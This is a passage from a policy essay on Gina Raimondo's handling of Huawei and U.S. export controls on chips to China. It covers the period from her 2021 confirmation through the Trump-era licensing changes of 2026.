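Six of the nine senators whom the House Republicans had quoted voted for Raimondo: the four Democrats, Romney and Susan Collins of Maine. Collins had called the legal condition on Huawei's removal "our amendment," so she clearly cared about the listing. Senators often give a new president the Cabinet he wants, so their votes do not show that they were satisfied with Raimondo's answers. Most Republicans evidently did not think the missing promise was reason enough to reject her.

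### Why she did not promise

Cruz called the promise "a very simple matter," and he had a point. Congress had already made it almost impossible to delist Huawei in the near future. Raimondo had one opportunity at the hearing, and several more in writing, to say that the law prevented her from delisting the company and that she had no wish to do so. That answer would have done her little harm and met much of the criticism.

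The refusal was still weak evidence of a softer China policy. The unfinished review could explain it just as well, and the written answers fit that explanation better. Policy was more likely to soften through licensing than through delisting, but Cruz's condition for lifting the hold did not cover licensing. He later joined Wicker, Cotton and others in asking Secretary Raimondo to stop unlawful shipments to companies on the list "like Huawei," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senators Urge Commerce Department to Prevent Unlawful Shipments to Huawei*.

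Raimondo's answers suggest a procedural defence, that she had not yet been briefed and that several agencies decide together who belongs on the list. She had presumably not seen the classified intelligence on these companies either. This is a good reason not to vouch for every entry on a long list, and a reasonable answer about DJI, which BIS had added only the month before the hearing.

The argument is less convincing for Huawei. The government had published its reasons for the listing, prosecutors had brought charges, and Congress had passed a law that named the company. Classified intelligence was more likely to strengthen the case for the listing than to overturn it.

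Raimondo was less cautious about network equipment. She said flatly that American networks would not use equipment from untrusted vendors, although the FCC, an independent agency, was responsible for much of that work. She had no more authority over the FCC than over the other departments that vote on the Entity List. But the White House had a position on equipment, which Psaki had announced on 27 January and Raimondo repeated. On the Entity List, Psaki had announced only a review, which is probably the main reason Raimondo would not go further.

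## Her record in office and what remains of it

Huawei stayed on the Entity List throughout Raimondo's time as Secretary, from March 2021 to January 2025, so the removal Cruz had warned about never happened. The dispute moved to the licences that let suppliers keep selling to the company, about which Raimondo had promised almost nothing.

### Licences for Huawei

Her department first tightened the controls on Huawei slightly, amending some existing licences in March 2021 so that suppliers could no longer sell the company items for use in 5G devices. It otherwise kept the Trump administration's licensing policy, including the easier terms for 4G.

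That October the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing figures at McCaul's request. Freifeld and Alper reported in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (2021) that officials had approved 69 per cent of applications from Huawei's suppliers in just over five months, granting 113 licences worth $61 billion. Suppliers to the chipmaker SMIC had received another 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion. Rubio called this further proof that Biden was not taking the Chinese threat seriously.

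The $61 billion is weak evidence against Raimondo herself. The approvals ran from 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, according to a letter from McCaul published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023). Trump was president for nearly half of that period, and Raimondo was in office only for the last seven weeks. Eighty of the 113 licences covered goods that needed a licence only because the buyer was on the list. The department objected to the release of an "arbitrary snapshot" and said that suppliers use only about half of all licences. It also pointed out that the Trump administration had written the policy, but acknowledged that the Biden administration had kept it.

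Later figures are less favourable to Raimondo, who ran the department for ten months of 2021, because they show no sign of a stricter policy. From 2018 to 2023, BIS approved licences worth $335 billion for sales to all listed Chinese parties, including $222 billion in 2021 alone, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Document* (2024), a Reuters report on a department summary. Most of the increase in 2021 came from demand. Companies applied to sell $560 billion of goods that year, and approvals amounted to about 40 per cent of that, compared with about 35 per cent over the other five years.

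Republicans also complained that the department was slow to punish companies that sold to Huawei without a licence. In August 2021 Wicker asked BIS how many licences companies had sought under the August 2020 rule on foreign-made products, and how many it had granted and denied. BIS officials had already told his staff that the law let them withhold such information, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Questions Commerce Department's Enforcement of Huawei-related Rule*. His staff then reported that Seagate, an American hard-drive maker, had probably broken the rule for as long as a year. In November he, Cruz and six other Republicans wrote to Raimondo that "lax enforcement" would encourage other suppliers to do the same, the committee announced.

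They were largely right about Seagate. In April 2023 BIS fined the company $300 million for shipping more than seven million drives to Huawei, the bureau's largest penalty of its kind at the time. The shipments had ended a year and a half earlier.

BIS also lacked a permanent head for Raimondo's first year. House Republicans had wanted an Under Secretary with national security experience. Biden chose Alan Estevez, a long-serving Pentagon official, but the Senate did not confirm him until March 2022.

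The department seems to have become much stricter towards Huawei during 2022. In January 2023, *U.S. stops granting export licenses for China's Huawei*, by Freifeld, Alper and Nellis, cited three people who said officials had stopped approving licences for most items. One said the administration was drafting a formal policy of denial covering products below the 5G level, including 4G, Wi-Fi and AI items. The department would not confirm this. A month later Estevez told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Huawei policy was still "under assessment," two years after Psaki announced her "ongoing review." McCaul replied that BIS appeared to deny "few if any" licences.

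On the day Estevez testified, McCaul released more data showing that BIS had approved over $23 billion of licences for listed Chinese companies in the first three months of 2022 and denied only 8 per cent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023). These figures predate the reported halt, so they do not disprove it. According to VnExpress, BIS replied that four departments decide on licences together and that exporters mostly apply when they expect approval. BIS again noted that Trump-era policies for some well-known companies carried no presumption of denial. Although this described the policy fairly, it was a poor defence because the administration had had two years to change it.

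Raimondo preferred to talk about additions to the list. At a Senate hearing on her department's fiscal 2024 budget, she said she had put over 200 Chinese companies on it and would "not hesitate" to add more, WTTL reported. She had made that promise in almost the same words in her written answers before confirmation.

### The phone and the revoked licences

In August 2023 Raimondo visited Beijing, where Chinese leaders asked her to reduce export controls. She refused but assured them that the United States did "not seek to decouple" from China, as McDonald reported in *Gina Raimondo's double message to China* (2023). During her visit Huawei unveiled the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China by SMIC. The processor was several years behind the best chips but more advanced than Washington had meant to let China produce.

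Raimondo downplayed the phone. She told a House committee that September that she had no evidence China could make such chips in large numbers, and the following April she called the technology "years behind what we have in the United States," Fortune (2024) reported. Her critics thought the phone showed that the controls had failed. SMIC had made the chip with Dutch and American technology, according to *Huawei’s licenses to buy chips from Qualcomm and Intel revoked* (Hawkins and Wasson, 2024). That supports both views, since China still depended on foreign machines but SMIC had managed to obtain enough of them.

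The department came under more direct pressure in April 2024, when Huawei released another product, a laptop with an advanced Intel processor that could run AI software. Rubio and Elise Stefanik, a House Republican, urged Raimondo to revoke every Huawei licence at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Revoking Huawei’s Export Licenses*. Intel had been supplying processors for Huawei's laptops under a licence from the Trump administration.

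On 7 May 2024 the department revoked licences held by Intel and Qualcomm, and both companies confirmed this in filings (Clarke, 2024, *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*). McCaul, who had been briefed, said the decision blocked "any chips sold to Huawei." The effect on trade was small, because Qualcomm's business with Huawei was already ending and Huawei sold few computers. By early July the department had revoked eight Huawei licences. The approvals it still described covered items including office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors.

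Huawei faced tighter controls when Raimondo left office than when she arrived. Most of the change came late in her tenure and without a published rule, so outsiders had to infer it from leaks and company filings.

### Controls on chips rather than companies

Her department made a bigger change on 7 October 2022, when BIS issued rules for China as a whole. One part covered the chips used to train and run large AI systems, and computers containing them. Another covered equipment and parts for Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory chips. Processors counted as advanced if they were of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer. Americans also needed a licence to help such a factory, even if nothing they supplied came from the United States, so American engineers left several Chinese plants within days. New versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule extended the chip controls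 to products made abroad.

Unlike an Entity List entry, the October 2022 rules depend mainly on what the product can do and where it is going, so they can apply to a Chinese buyer with no record of misconduct.

Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium backed by the Shenzhen government in late 2020, and the new company could buy American technology again. McCaul and 13 other House Republicans asked Raimondo in August 2021 to consider listing Honor, but received a reply of just over a page, according to correspondence published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023). Under a country-wide rule, such a sale does not restore access to the products the rule covers.

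In a March 2021 letter, Rubio and McCaul quoted Raimondo's promise to use the "full breadth" of her department's powers and asked her to restrict SMIC's access to equipment capable of making 16-nanometre chips. Nineteen months later she applied a similar threshold to every Chinese chip factory. Her critics were reasonable to complain about the delay, but her controls went further than the ones they had accused her of planning to weaken.

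The chip rule required a licence only for chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on processing power and one on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the A800 for China with the same processing power as its existing A100, but reduced the transfer speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. That was below the second limit, so the A800 needed no licence. Chinese companies could link many A800s and train large models almost as well as with A100s.

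In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed limit and judged chips by processing power, both in total and relative to their size, which brought the A800 under the controls. BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated, because buyers could otherwise go through a third country or a foreign subsidiary. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power but plenty of fast memory and was useful for running models that were already trained.

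BIS revised the rules again on 2 December 2024, restricting high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List. Officials were still using both product restrictions and company listings, partly because a factory could buy equipment for permitted older chips and use it for newer ones.

The last and widest measure was the AI diffusion rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost every country and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy the chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Everyone else faced quotas of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips per country through 2027, with larger amounts for approved companies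 and governments that made security agreements. The rule also controlled the unpublished weights, or learned numerical values, of the most powerful AI models. Unlike her earlier rules, which were meant to keep chips from China, this one would have let Washington influence where in the world companies built large AI data centres.

### Allies and American industry

Before her confirmation, Raimondo had said that she wanted to align controls with allies and spare American companies needless harm. But Washington initially acted alone when it announced the October 2022 rules, and most of them took effect within two weeks, before companies could comment. American equipment makers, including KLA, the company Peters had asked her about, lost sales in China that Japanese and Dutch rivals could still make.

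Japan and the Netherlands agreed to similar limits in January 2023, after the United States had acted, and their rules took effect that July and September. The December 2024 package rewarded cooperation by exempting countries with comparable controls from some of the rules it applied abroad. The administration was thus fairly successful at getting allies to adopt similar controls, though it acted first and pressed them to follow. The diffusion rule strained this approach because it put several European Union members, including Poland and Portugal, in the group of countries subject to quotas.

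Raimondo tried to keep the most advanced chips out of China while leaving the rest of the market open. Martin's *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (2023) takes its title from her declaration in December 2023, when she also warned companies against redesigning products to get under the limits. About a week later she said that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China," as quoted in Wccftech's *US Commerce Secretary Calls NVIDIA A “Good Partner”*. The two statements are consistent because she exempted most commercial chips and objected only to those that would let China "train their frontier models," according to ExecutiveGov's *Gina Raimondo on Permissible Sale of Nvidia’s AI Chips to China*. In practice the limit kept changing, and Nvidia twice designed a product for the Chinese market, only for her department to narrow that market or her successors to close it.

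The diffusion rule was the hardest to reconcile with Raimondo's promises to industry. She had told senators that her department would fully analyse changes to the controls before they took effect. It may have done so internally, but the companies affected had little say. BIS opened a 120-day comment period only when it published the rule, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed the rule out without meaningful consultation.

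Raimondo had also promised Blunt to review the January 2021 order on cloud providers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule under the order that would require American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it had not issued a final rule when she left.

### Chip grants and AI at NIST

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 supplied the money that she and the senators had discussed at her confirmation hearing, including about $39 billion for factories. Her department awarded nearly $8 billion to Intel and $6.6 billion to TSMC for its Arizona plants. The awards were part of a plan to make a fifth of the world's most advanced chips in the United States, a goal described in Rhode Island PBS's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Offers a Parting Shot at Trump*.

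NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, two years after the hearing. It is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Congress had ordered it before Biden nominated Raimondo.

Raimondo had more to do with the US AI Safety Institute, which she announced in November 2023 and placed at NIST. It developed tests for dangerous capabilities and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their models before release. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. The network was one way of involving allies, which Blackburn had asked Raimondo about nearly four years earlier.

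### Her verdict on the controls

In March 2024 Raimondo said that the United States would "do whatever it takes" to keep advanced chips from China (Calonzo and Heijmans, 2024, *U.S. will 'do whatever it takes' to curb China's access*). But in December she told the *Wall Street Journal* that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo*).

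People often quote the "fool's errand" remark without the rest of what she said. In the longer version of the interview, which Nenni reposted as *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a ‘Fool’s Errand’*, Raimondo still considers it important to keep sensitive technology from Beijing. She thought of the controls as "speed bumps" that could slow China while the United States moved ahead. Controls that only slow China can still be worth having, and she had talked about investing as well as defending since her hearing. But she had promised more than speed bumps when she said "whatever it takes", and three weeks after the interview her department published its most ambitious control.

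She blamed some of the weakness on a lack of money. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, recalled Raimondo saying that BIS had the same budget as a decade earlier but twice as many licence applications. Cantwell was questioning Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee to succeed Raimondo, and asked him what would happen to Raimondo's diffusion rule. Lutnick was as noncommittal as Raimondo had been about Huawei, replying that he could not predict the rule's future because he had not been confirmed.

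### The position in late 2026

Nothing suggests that the second Trump administration has removed Huawei from the Entity List. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export rules.

On the same day, BIS said it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it, two days before companies had to comply. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend the dozens of countries in the rule's second tier. In June, Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center stayed at NIST and kept testing models, with more attention to national security and foreign competitors. That September, it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

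Trump changed the chip controls most through licensing. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with Raimondo's rules, but it reversed that decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). The Wire China (2025) said export controls had become "bargaining chips" in trade talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the publication that controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation."

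In January 2026 BIS eased its restrictions on exporting the H200, a chip that Raimondo's rules had kept out of China. Applications now receive case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if the seller meets certain conditions. For example, Nvidia must show that American buyers have enough chips, and a third party must inspect the shipments, according to Newsday (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that the H200 delivers roughly six times the performance of the H20 and that the US government takes 25 per cent of the sales. The most advanced chips remain barred.

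Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to a Commerce official's testimony reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

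On 16 November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again, after suspicions that a Singapore company had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that exporters also need licences for five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The diffusion rule would have covered all five, so the administration has brought back a small part of the policy it discarded.

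Complaints about licensing have also returned, now from both parties. Cantwell wrote to Lutnick that month that America could not keep its lead in AI if his department "fails to enforce its own controls," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Three days after the new rule, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing data under the same export control law that McCaul had used, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

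*Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. As with the Huawei figures of 2021, an approval did not mean a sale had taken place. BIS replied that the release showed its "long track record of transparency with Congress."
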